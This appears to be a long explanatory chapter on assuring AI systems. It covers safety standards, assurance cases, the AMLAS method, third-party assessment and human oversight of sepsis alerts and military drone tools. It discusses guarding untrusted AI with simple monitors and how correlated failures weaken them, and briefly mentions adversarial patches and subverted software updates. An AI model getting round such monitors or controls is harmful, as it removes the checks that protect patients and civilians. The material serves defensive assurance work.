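A hospital considering the sepsis alert now has test results, a risk rating and a statement of intended use, and the maker will probably supply several certificates. The chief medical officer still has to decide whether this evidence justifies switching the alert on. Somebody has to work out what each certificate covers, then combine the evidence into an argument that other people can check.

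### What the standards cover

Suppose the maker is certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. An outside auditor has confirmed that the company assigns responsibility for its AI, assesses the risks and corrects the problems it finds. The auditor has not tested the alert, which could still miss most cases of sepsis. *此安全非彼安全* (Zhao, 2026), an article on the Chinese words for "safety" and "security", explains that standards of this kind specify what an organisation should manage. Someone still has to turn them into claims about a particular system.

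The other standards come closer to the product, but each leaves something open:

| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | Whether any one product works |
| ISO 14971 | How a device maker finds, controls and accepts risks | How much risk is acceptable |
| IEC 62304 | How a device maker writes, tests and maintains software | Whether a model's training data and accuracy are good enough |
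| BS 30440 | What evidence a supplier should have for a health AI product, from first idea to monitoring | The lowest acceptable score for a given use |
| DCB0129 | How a supplier of health software in England manages clinical risk | Whether a particular hospital can use the product safely |
| DCB0160 | How the hospital or other health body manages that risk | How accurate the product must be |
| Good machine learning practice | Ten principles for makers of medical devices | Pass marks, and any certificate |
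| Defence Standard 00-056 | Safety management for British military equipment, including a safety case | What evidence is enough for a learned model |
| Defence Standard 00-055 | Safety of the software and other programmable parts in that equipment | The same |

IEC 62304 grades software by the worst injury it could contribute to. The sepsis alert would probably fall in the top class, so the maker would have to document its design in detail. But the maker could fully document the program that runs the model and still have no evidence that the training records resembled the hospital's patients.

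DCB0129 requires the supplier to have a clinician trained in safety oversee a hazard log and a written safety case, and DCB0160 then requires the same of the hospital. The hospital needs its own log and safety case because the supplier cannot know local conditions, such as whether night nurses carry phones. Neither standard was written with machine learning in mind. According to the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, NHS Digital, which then ran the health service's IT in England, drew on a York method for its supplementary guidance.

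The American, Canadian and British device regulators published the good machine learning practice principles in 2021, and an international forum of regulators issued its own version in January 2025. The principles include keeping training and test data separate and testing the person and the AI as a team. They are sensible, but nobody certifies that a maker has followed them.

Many safety standards for ordinary software rely on integrity levels, which require engineers to use stricter methods when a failure could be worse. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) argues that this approach can hardly work for machine learning. The top level in one widely used scheme allows one failure in every 10,000 to 100,000 uses. Learned classifiers typically get one answer in every 10 to 1,000 wrong, even after engineers have applied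 many of the usual precautions. The schemes also never state how well each method has to work against software faults, so nobody can say which methods for machine learning would be equally good.

The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed their original deadline of April 2025 for the standards supporting the AI Act. Their draft on quality management went out for public comment that October, and they were then aiming to finish the main set by the end of 2026. The delay was one reason the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's high-risk duties. Once the Commission has officially listed a standard, regulators will presume that a maker who follows it meets the duties it covers. Without a listed standard, a maker has to show compliance with the Act's own broad wording. Adler and Klaes describe a similar gap for factory robots. The standards behind the EU's machinery rules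 assumed that people had programmed the software in detail, so a maker could hardly show that a robot with learned safety functions complied, even if it would have made the factory safer.

### How an assurance case works

An assurance case starts with a claim that someone wants to rely on. "The sepsis alert is safe" is too vague to support or refute. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper about robots, recommends that this claim specify the system's version, tasks and operating conditions, who has authority over it, and what risk is acceptable. For the alert, the claim might be, "When version 2.3 is used on this hospital's adult wards to prompt a nurse's examination, the risk of late treatment is no higher than the agreed limit."

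The context comes next. It states which definition of a term such as sepsis is being used, and lists the assumptions, such as that the laboratory returns blood results within an hour. An assumption may have to be enforced as a rule. In an example from Adler and Klaes, an infrared camera detects factory workers only if their body heat shows through their clothes, so the factory may have to restrict what they wear.

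The writer then splits the top claim into sub-claims and explains why the top claim holds if all of them do. The writer either splits each sub-claim again or supports it with evidence, which can come from the design, the development process, past experience, tests or mathematical analysis (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019, *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*). Engineers often draw the result as a tree of boxes in Goal Structuring Notation.

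The last step is to look for doubts that would defeat a claim. Some doubts concern the evidence, such as whether the staff who reviewed the records mislabelled some patients. Others concern the reasoning, such as whether an accurate result from a hospital with younger patients supports the claim. Zhao gives an example of a doubt from another profession. In the safety case for a self-driving car, engineers claim to have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker then gets past the check on software updates and installs a version that changes how readily the car detects objects. A reviewer who thought only about accidents would probably not ask about the update system, and the same could happen with the drone tool.

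The main advantage of an assurance case over a checklist is that the reasoning is written down. Adler and Klaes point out that an auditor can check every document a standard requires, while the argument that those documents together show that a system is safe stays implicit in the standard. This does no harm until one of the standard's assumptions, such as that safety functions are simple, stops being true.

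### The AMLAS method

The York method gives developers a ready-made structure for this kind of assurance case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each ending with a standard argument pattern for the team to fill in.

In stage 1 the team takes the safety requirements for the whole system and decides which of them the learned component has to meet. The team does not yet name a technology or statistic, so the requirement for the alert might be "prompt a nurse to examine patients who are developing sepsis, early enough for treatment to help". The team also has to account for local practice and whatever surrounds the model, including other safeguards that reduce the burden on it and people who may trust it too readily. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of models that predict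 deaths among intensive care patients with COVID-19. The models' predictions depend heavily on each hospital's admission criteria, which change with demand for beds.

In Stage 2, the team turns the requirement into figures. These must cover both performance and robustness, which is how well the model copes with inputs somewhat different from its training data. In the guidance's running example, a car has to identify pedestrians at a crossing in their correct position. The team defines this as within five pixels of the true position, whatever the person's pose and across a stated range of light. The figures can miss part of what the requirement meant. For example, reading a 40 mph sign as 30 or as 70 is one error either way, but reading it as 70 is far more dangerous. Experts therefore review the figures, or the team simulates a system that meets them and checks whether it behaves safely.

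The third stage concerns data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Each of these can fail separately:

- X-rays from machines that British hospitals don't use may be irrelevant to a British product.
- A system that sorts road signs into 43 types, at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, has 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations to cover. Few teams could fill them all, so the team has to say which are empty and why that is tolerable.
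- Labels can be wrong. In one study of eye scans, a model's errors fell by 30% when the same three specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of majority vote.
- DeepMind trained a model for acute kidney injury on records that were 93.6% male, though hospitals would use it for women too.

The team divides the data into three sets: one for building the model, one for the developers' own tests and one that the developers never see. The people who collect the third set look for realistic ways to make the model fail.

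In stage 4 the developers train several candidate models and log their choices, including the threshold. The log matters because more than one model may reach the minimum accuracy for every type of object. If five do, and each is best at a different type, somebody has to choose among them, and the right choice may differ between urban and rural areas.

In Stage 5, people independent of the developers carry out verification using the hidden data. They can also use mathematical proof, though the result may not mean much to a buyer. For example, a proof that a classifier gives the same answer for one picture when its pixel values change by less than 0.06 does not show how well the classifier performs in rain.

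In the final stage, the team puts the model into the real system. They test it in realistic scenarios, perhaps while an older system is still in control, and set up checks that the assumptions still hold. They also predict the model's errors and design the system to tolerate them. In the pedestrian example, the model need only be right in 80% of video frames, because the system uses the majority result from several frames. With five independent frames, the majority would be right 94% of the time, but neighbouring frames are rarely independent, so the real gain is smaller.

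If verification fails, the team goes back to the data or even the requirements. The process produces a lot of documentation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a car's emergency braking system, lists 34 pieces of safety evidence.

### What AMLAS found in a sepsis system, and what it leaves out

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applies the method's principles to the AI Clinician, an experimental system that recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers defined four types of dangerous decision, such as giving almost no treatment to a patient with very low blood pressure, and used old intensive care records to count how often doctors had made them and how often the AI would have. Doctors made them at 21,489 of 984,269 decision points (2.2%), and the original AI would have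 made them at 20,079. The team then added a penalty for these decisions and retrained the system, which reduced its number to 18,929, 12% below the doctors' total.

The study is a good model for presenting evidence because a single table sets out each hazard, the harm it could do, its frequency and the remaining doubts. One doubt is that doctors have no agreed threshold for low blood pressure. Another is that many of the patients whom doctors left untreated were otherwise fairly well, so some of those decisions may have been right. The improvement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team penalised four decisions and then scored the system on the same four, using the training records. An assessor following stage 5 would want the count repeated on records the developers had never seen. Festor and colleagues describe the system as a proof of concept and don't propose using it as it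 is.

AMLAS also covers only the learned component. It assumes someone else has set the right safety requirements for the whole system, and it doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* criticises methods of this type for not fully addressing how clinicians and AI work together. York has since published a broader approach, the BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument, which covers the whole system and its social setting, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*.

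The original guidance mainly addresses models that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed, such as the sepsis alert and the drone tool. The AI Clinician learned from rewards instead. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the method for such systems, but finds that the stages overlap. The reward developers choose in stage 4 affects what the system explores, which changes the data they were supposed to have settled in stage 3.

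### The American proposal for defence

In the United States, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose a similar process for the Pentagon in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. Most of the team work in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, but their proposal is not policy. The framework's top claim is that the system will do what its owners intend, within its defined scope and without unacceptable risk. This covers effectiveness as well as safety, so a drone tool meant to find tanks would fail if it found none, even if it harmed nobody.

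In the first phase, "prepare for assurance", the team writes down the military need, the system's design and its uses, including foreseeable misuse. It splits the top claim into sub-claims and decides what evidence each needs, who will review the case and who can accept it. It also plans how to keep the case valid later. For the drone tool, the team should write "no snow" into the scope during this phase, before test results give anyone a reason to resist the limit.

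In the "establish assurance" phase, the team plans an assessment, carries it out, analyses the results, makes improvements and checks that they worked. Reviewers then examine the case, and the cycle repeats until the people named in the plan accept the top claim. In the third phase, "maintain assurance", the team monitors the system in use and reassesses it after incidents and major changes.

Kapusta and colleagues want a single assurance case because the Pentagon's specialists usually work separately. In their example, a security team looks for ordinary software flaws and a safety board checks that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable. Neither notices that someone could make the robot swerve by putting a specially printed patch in front of its camera, so the robot passes both reviews. A single case should also save time because the same test report can support several claims, so the developer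 need not rerun the test for each office.

The framework's weakness is its definition of success. A system counts as "assured" when the relevant stakeholders have sufficient confidence in the top claim and have accepted the case. The framework doesn't specify a level of performance or risk, the test methods or who fills which role. This lets it fit anything from a logistics program to a missile, but a team under pressure could also write a modest plan, pick friendly reviewers and quickly get its system counted as assured.

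### A fragment for the sepsis alert

Suppose the hospital has run the alert silently for three months on 6,000 adult inpatients, 240 of whom developed sepsis. All the figures here are invented. The requirement includes the earlier thresholds of 60% and 20%. The alert must also flag at least 30% of septic patients before staff begin treatment.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main doubt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
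| 1. The requirement covers what matters | Review by ward nurses, doctors and patients' representatives | The reviewers may have forgotten a group, such as surgical patients | Accept |
| 2. The alert flags at least 60% of septic patients, and at least 20% of flagged patients have sepsis | It flagged 168 of 240 (70%); of 700 flagged patients, 168 had sepsis (24%) | Doctors may have overlooked some cases, which nobody then counted | Accept |
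| 3. It flags at least 30% of septic patients before treatment begins | It flagged 36 of 240 in time (15%) | The recorded treatment times may be wrong | Fails |
| 4. Nurses examine flagged patients within the hour | None, because no nurse saw an alert | Nurses may start to ignore alerts | Open |

The assessor should first check that the failure is real. The other 132 flagged patients had already received antibiotics, but some may have received them for another reason, such as a routine dose before surgery. If the assessor reads the notes and finds 12 such patients, the figure rises to 48 of 240, or 20%, and the sub-claim still fails.

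The top claim then fails too, because the argument needed all four sub-claims. Good results on sub-claim 2 can't make up for this, since they measure something else. Nurses would examine 700 patients to help at most 48, or nearly 15 examinations for each patient whose treatment might start sooner. That workload matters even if, as the maker may say, a late alert does no harm.

The hospital could try a lower threshold. Suppose this flags 80 septic patients in time (33%), but the number of flagged patients rises to 1,300, of whom 204 have sepsis. Only 16% of the alerts are then right, so sub-claim 2 fails. If no threshold satisfies both sub-claims, the hospital can reject the alert or narrow its use, perhaps to surgical wards if staff there tend to notice sepsis late. That would be a new claim and would need new records, because a ward chosen for its good results will usually show worse results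 when tested again.

The hospital could also legitimately lower the 30% target if the chief medical officer decides that helping one septic patient in five is worth the nurses' time, and records why. The assessor shouldn't lower it quietly so that the case passes. The failed claim should stay in the document so that the next reader knows the hospital changed the target after seeing the result.

Sub-claim 4 needs a different kind of test, with live alerts on a few wards, because results for the software alone are a poor guide to whether the sub-claim holds. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* describes Danish research on software that recognises cardiac arrest during emergency calls. The software did better than the human operators, but the operators did not improve significantly when they had its help. Too many false alarms may have made them lose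 confidence in it, or they may already have been so good that they had little room to improve.

### Putting less trust in the model

Even a well-built case may contain a risk that nobody can quantify. The Military Aviation Authority, Britain's military air safety regulator, addresses this in *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), a notice to everyone it oversees. It warns that AI may bring safety risks that are "difficult to quantify" in a safety case, because engineers cannot specify and check a learned model in as much detail as ordinary software. It says it can't yet prescribe how to resolve this "without architectural mitigation", meaning safeguards in the design around the AI. In its view, testing every foreseeable condition is not feasible and is no substitute for sound development.

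In the notice, the authority accepts that AI may improve air safety, and asks applicants to set out the risks, and the uncertainty about their size, in the safety case. For early uses, it recommends models that stay fixed after training and work only within defined conditions. It also recommends simple monitors, built with traditional methods, that limit what the whole system can do. For drones outside the full certification process, it mentions manual overrides and "kill" switches. It lists AMLAS among the guidance that applicants can use.

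The notice covers AI that affects an aircraft's flight path, engines or safety features. It largely doesn't apply to the drone tool, which only draws boxes. It would apply if the army let the drone steer itself to circle whatever the tool had found. Engineers could then add a small conventional program that blocks any command to leave a set area or drop below a set height. They could check that program almost completely, and its limits would hold however badly the detector performed.

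In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby recommend treating the AI as an untrusted part and relying on simpler components to guard it. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they go further and argue that people should stop trying to make AI models safe in themselves and instead build systems that use AI safely.

This works well when a simple rule can describe the danger, as with flying below 100 metres but not with missing a tank under a tree. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that a guard for a vision system may itself need AI, and that systems built around a language model will probably need more AI to check them. The sepsis alert is somewhere in between. The hospital could add a fixed rule that messages a nurse whenever blood pressure falls below a set figure, whatever the model's score. The rule would catch some of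 the patients the model misses, but not those whose blood pressure stays normal until late.

A guard also helps less if it fails at the same time as the AI. Suppose a model and a separate check each miss one danger in 100. If their failures are independent, both will miss only one in 10,000. But if a fifth of the model's misses come from a faulty sensor that the check also uses, both will miss about one in 500, roughly 20 times as many. An assurance case that multiplies the two rates will therefore look much stronger than it is. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering such shared causes.

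### When the case becomes paperwork

The Military Aviation Authority exists partly because a safety case failed. In September 2006, an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. BAE Systems had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before, but it had missed this danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the government's review, reported in 2009 that the Nimrod safety case was full of errors and had become a paperwork exercise. The people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they set out to document its safety rather than question it. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave recommended short, readable cases written by people who know the aircraft. He wanted to call them "risk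 cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe.

The same thing could easily happen with the sepsis alert, because a hospital that has already paid for it and knows that hundreds of others use it will be inclined to assume that it works. Two warning signs are an assurance case with no failed or open claims and a list of doubts that the developers wrote without input from anyone else.

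Software that writes the assurance case could make this worse. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, a talk on whether AI would do any better, Bloomfield (2025) describes people who produce good cases because they struggle. If struggling is how engineers discover what they don't know, they lose that chance to learn when a language model fills in all 34 AMLAS documents for them. The model could still be useful for searching a finished case for doubts that its writers missed.

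### Would another assessor agree?

An honest argument can also persuade one reader and not another. There is little published evidence on how often assessors agree about assurance cases. Bloomfield asks on one slide, "Why did I prefer the 'worse' safety report?", which is worrying because Bloomfield has long experience of reading such reports.

Rates of agreement between assessors need careful interpretation because some agreement happens by chance. If two assessors each accept 80% of cases without considering the contents, they will both accept 64% and both reject 4%, so they will agree on 68%. A regulator could learn more by giving several assessors the same case with a serious flaw planted in it, such as test records that were also used for training, and counting how many find it.

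Narrow claims are easier to assess. Two assessors could argue at length about whether the sepsis alert is "acceptably safe", but they should agree that 20% is below the 30% threshold. They may still disagree about whether 30% was the right threshold or whether three months was a long enough test, but those disagreements are easy to see, and the person who accepts the risk can settle them.

### Evidence the buyer cannot see

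AMLAS requires a claim that the training data were good enough, but the hospital will rarely see those data. The maker treats them as a trade secret, and patients' privacy may also prevent sharing. For example, a hospital that saw only the maker's accuracy figure for the first Epic model could not have known that the model had learned from billing codes.

The hospital's own silent test fills much of the gap because it measures the alert on the patients it will be used for. But three months of records will contain few cases of sepsis in some groups, such as transplant patients, so the hospital would need to know whether the training data included such cases. If the maker won't say, the assurance case should record that the claim is unsupported for those patients.

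Adler and Klaes suggest a partial solution, in which each supplier writes an assurance case for its component, stating what it guarantees and under what assumptions. The buyer then checks that its setting meets those assumptions. This works only if someone other than the supplier has checked the guarantee.

### Bringing in a third party

An outside assessor could see the data in confidence and report only the conclusion. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a process for this in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, borrowing from accountancy. The assessor identifies and interviews the people who lead, design, build, install and use the system, and those affected by it, and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then uses a scoring guide to rate each part of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate ratings for the team's process and its results.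 The system as a whole gets one of four grades. A maker who withholds the data gets the lowest, "inadequate access to perform the evaluation", rather than no grade.

Kim and colleagues tried the process on two systems. One, already retired, had labelled business documents at a large company, and the other, still in testing, helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second, then asked six experts for their views of the process. They report early evidence that the process is usable in different organisations and reveals problems specific to each system. They also found that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of the assessment within a project matters.

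This evidence is encouraging but limited. The people who ran both trials had helped to design the process, so the trials can't show whether someone who hadn't would reach the same grades. Neither system was medical or military. Kim and colleagues say that a real test of effectiveness would take a randomised study over several years. They also cite earlier research that found about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI came with no evidence that they were usable or worked.

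The scoring guide gives every category equal weight, which makes different systems easier to compare but works poorly for the sepsis alert. An alert that comes too late for most patients fails at its purpose, and excellent records of how the team chose its model would not make up for that. A hospital could use the guide to find gaps, then use the assurance case to decide which of them matter.

Independent review can also fail. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports. A hospital that hires an assessor for the sepsis alert should therefore ask the assessor to show what they checked. The assessor could rerun the count of patients flagged before treatment, list the documents they read, and explain how they tried to defeat at least one claim.

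## Designing human oversight that works

The assurance case for the sepsis alert left one claim unresolved, that nurses would examine flagged patients within the hour. The drone tool depends on a similar claim, that an analyst will reject the box when the tool wrongly draws one around a farm truck. Nearly all the official rules call for a person at such points, but they differ on what that person must be able to do, and few specify anything an inspector could measure.

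### The official formulas

| Formula | Where it comes from | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Pentagon directive 3000.09 | Which level is appropriate |
| "Context-appropriate human involvement" | UK Ministry of Defence | Who takes part, and when |
| Meaningful human control | Campaigners, scholars and many governments | What counts as meaningful |
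| Human oversight | Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | How often the overseer has to succeed |
| A clinician reviews each output | Medical practice and US rules on decision support | Whether the clinician really checks |

The American phrase is deliberately vague. In a 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government argued that no fixed level of judgment suits every weapon. It also preferred "judgment" to "control", because someone who launches a homing missile can judge whether to fire but can't steer it afterwards. The distinction is reasonable, but it gives an inspector nothing to test. ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), an advocacy group's letter to the armed services committees of Congress, objects that the phrase is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote.

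It is unclear how binding the phrase still is. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (March 2026) says that Hegseth's January strategy "apparently removed" the requirement. But Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (July 2026) still described it as existing policy, so it seems to have remained in place, at least formally. President Trump has since ordered an update of the policy, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

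The British phrase is at least as flexible, since the ministry accepts that "involvement" can mean setting a weapon's limits in advance.

Article 14 of the AI Act is the most detailed of the five. Makers must design a high-risk system so that its overseers can understand its limits, notice faults, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under the article, overseers must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two people must generally verify each match separately, which an inspector could check quickly. None of these duties apply to an army's drone tool, and they won't apply to medical devices until August 2028.

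Clinicians can review an AI tool's output only if they have something to check it against. A nurse can't retrace the hundreds of small decision trees behind a sepsis score, but can take the patient's pulse. A defence analyst checking a drone tool's output usually has only the video that the tool has already searched.

"Meaningful human control" began as a campaigners' phrase and still has no agreed definition. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, draw on two earlier reviews to list what most definitions have in common. Operators need training, clear information, a way to intervene and enough time to do so. The weapon must behave predictably in tests, and somebody must be accountable at every stage of its life. The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons has meanwhile moved to a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

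### Two conditions for meaningful control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, argues that having a person in the loop isn't enough, since someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little. It sets two conditions for meaningful human control.

The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A commander has a reason not to attack a truck full of farm labourers. The drone tool responds only to the shape of the truck, so it can't meet this condition alone. The tool, the analysts and the commander together might meet it, if one of them finds out who is in the truck and the others act on that information.

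Under the "tracing" condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible. A commander who doesn't know that the detector fails in snow can't satisfy this condition.

A system can meet one condition and fail the other. For example, an engineer may know exactly how a missile behaves and accept the blame for what it does, even though the missile does not respond to a white flag.

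A team can test whether decisions respond to reasons by changing one morally relevant fact and seeing whether the decision changes. It could run an exercise twice with the same truck, once with soldiers getting in and once with children. If the analysts and the commander reach the same decision both times, the arrangement as a whole is not responding to the most important fact, which is who is in the truck. The test is indirect because nobody can measure responsiveness to reasons itself. The people involved may also have conflicting reasons.

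### From control to command

Hepworth and colleagues think militaries should replace the goal of control with "meaningful human command", which treats the machine more like a junior officer. The commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine acts within them without further approval. Armies call this approach mission command when the subordinates are people.

Their main arguments are that an enemy can jam the radio link, so a weapon that needs constant supervision either stops working or carries on unsupervised, and that an enemy may act faster than a supervisor can. They add that it is odd to buy an autonomous system and then restrict its autonomy to satisfy a rule about control.

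The argument about jamming is good, because someone has to choose in advance what the machine does when the link drops. The comparison with a junior officer is weaker, because mission command depends on mutual trust and a shared understanding of what the commander wants. Hepworth and colleagues, in their own table of its principles, mark mutual trust as inapplicable to machines, and understanding, intent and initiative as "Yes and No". A lieutenant ordered to stop armoured vehicles from crossing a bridge would know, without being told, not to fire on a crew climbing out to surrender. The commander of a machine has to foresee that case, write it down, and then test whether the machine recognises it.

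The proposal would change little for the drone tool, because the analysts are available and the tool can't act. It matters more for the version that searches a valley and fires.

### Five things to check

Most of these formulas come down to whether the reviewer has enough time, information, competence and authority to refuse, and whether anyone keeps a record of refusals. An inspector can check each one:

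| Check | Sepsis alert | Drone tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time | On a busy night shift, how long after the message does the nurse reach the bed? | At peak load, how many seconds does an analyst spend on each box? |
| Information | Can the nurse see which readings raised the score, and how old they are? | Can the analyst see anything the detector didn't, such as a second camera or a dated map? |
| Competence | Does the nurse know which patients the alert tends to miss? | Can the analyst identify vehicles with the boxes switched off? |
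| Authority | Can the nurse dismiss an alert without a doctor's permission? | Can the analyst reject a box during a strike without having to justify it first? |
| Record | How often do nurses dismiss alerts, and how many of those patients had sepsis? | How often do analysts reject boxes, and how many of the rejections were right? |

Small software details can undermine the authority check. If confirming a box takes one click but rejecting it opens a form, tired analysts will confirm more boxes, even if the manual says they have the right to reject them.

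The record is the easiest of these to collect, but also the easiest to misread. If half the tool's boxes are around civilian vehicles, analysts who reject only 2% of boxes can't be checking properly. But analysts who rejected half the boxes at random would have the expected rejection rate, so the inspector should also plant known civilian vehicles in the queue, as when checking a risk rating.

### What fits into 60 seconds

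Suppose the drone tool marks 120 objects an hour with boxes and two analysts share the work equally. Each analyst has 60 seconds per box. They might spend 10 seconds finding the box in the picture, 15 playing the video around it, 15 comparing the vehicle with reference images, 10 checking the location against a list of protected sites, and 10 recording a decision.

Within a minute, a competent analyst can probably tell a tank from a tractor in a clear picture, but can't find out who is inside a vehicle, where it came from, or whether the list of protected sites is up to date. In the Syrian strike of 2019, an analyst could have confirmed in a minute that there was a vehicle. To learn that the men in it were driving home from an olive press, the analyst would have had to follow them for much longer or ask somebody on the ground.

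Even 60 seconds per box is optimistic. A 15-minute break each hour cuts it to 45. If both analysts have to check every box, as the AI Act requires for biometric matches, each has 30 seconds even without breaks. Boxes also arrive in bursts. If they arrive at random and each analyst has a separate queue, a box waits about four minutes on average when analysts spend 54 seconds on each one. At 60 seconds the queue keeps growing, and the analysts will speed up or skip some boxes.

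The team can make more time for review in several ways. It could add analysts, but spending ten minutes on every box would take 20 of them. Raising the detector's threshold would produce fewer boxes but miss more tanks. Sorting the boxes by difficulty needs no extra analysts. If 90 of the 120 boxes are easy and take 20 seconds each, they use 30 of the hour's 120 analyst-minutes and leave three minutes for each of the other 30. But someone has to decide which boxes are easy, and a farm truck that looks exactly like an army truck will be sorted as easy and get only 20 seconds.

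### How reviewers behave in experiments

Giving reviewers time and authority doesn't help if they simply agree with the machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

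| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The false "AI" was wrong far more often than a screening product should be, and nobody's health depended on the answers. Both facts could have changed how carefully the radiologists read, but they were still specialists doing a version of their daily work.

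Training people about AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had each taken 20 hours of training in using AI. They all saw ChatGPT's advice on six written cases, but for a randomly assigned group, the advice on three of the cases contained planted errors. That group scored 73%, against 85% for the others. Written cases may exaggerate the effect, but in the Kenyan clinics, more than half of the language model's harmful recommendations also ended up in real patients' final notes.

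The best-known military experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024), asked 9,000 members of the public in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After a first answer, some participants saw advice from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those who knew a little relied on it too much. The effect levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers behave the same way, a one-hour briefing on the drone tool could be worse than none. But soldiers may well behave differently, because the participants risked nothing and had no training in identifying aircraft.

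Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to review well. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish colonoscopy centres where experienced doctors began using AI that highlights possible growths. The researchers compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after.

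The study is observational and does not prove deskilling, although many people have cited it as proof. In the later period, doctors who did have the AI's help found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the original rate. Randomised trials have generally found that such AI raises detection, so something else may have changed, such as the mix of patients or the workload. Deskilling remains a plausible explanation for part of the drop, and it is easy to check for. A unit could switch the drone tool's boxes off for one hour a week and compare what its analysts find with their results from before the tool arrived.

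### When review makes the results worse

People can defer to bad advice, but they may also overrule good advice. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. People helped by AI usually did better than people alone, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better alone, while the combination tended to beat both when the person was better.

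Arithmetic explains much of this. Take the earlier example of hurried analysts who reject only 25 of the 50 civilian vehicles in every 1,000 boxes. If they also wrongly reject 4% of the 950 correct boxes, that adds 38 mistakes. The tool alone made 50 errors and the tool with its reviewers makes 63. In general, review lowers the total only if

share of errors caught × error rate > share of correct outputs overruled × (1 − error rate)

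If the machine has a 5% error rate and analysts catch half the errors, they can overrule at most 2.6% of the correct boxes before their review adds more errors than it removes. If engineers cut the error rate to 1%, the limit falls to 0.5%. Reviewers therefore have to be more precise as the machine improves, while getting less practice at finding mistakes.

This is a serious argument for removing people from some decisions, probably including a ship's defence against fast missiles. It is weaker for the drone tool, because the errors aren't equally serious. The 38 wrongly rejected boxes are military vehicles that the army may find again later, while the 25 correctly rejected boxes are civilian vehicles that might otherwise have been attacked. A commander could sensibly accept more errors overall to halve the number of civilian vehicles wrongly identified as military. The army would also need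 to know that the tool alone makes only 50 errors where the drone is flying.

In most of the experiments, the person and the AI also had the same information. A nurse who examines the patient adds information the score lacks, so the hospital has better reason to expect a gain than the army does if its analysts only look again at the same frame.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Reported death tolls range from about 150 to 175, including more than 120 children. US forces were using Maven heavily at the time. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. The first day's figure averages one target every 86 seconds, but this doesn't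 show how long anyone spent on each, since many teams can work at once.

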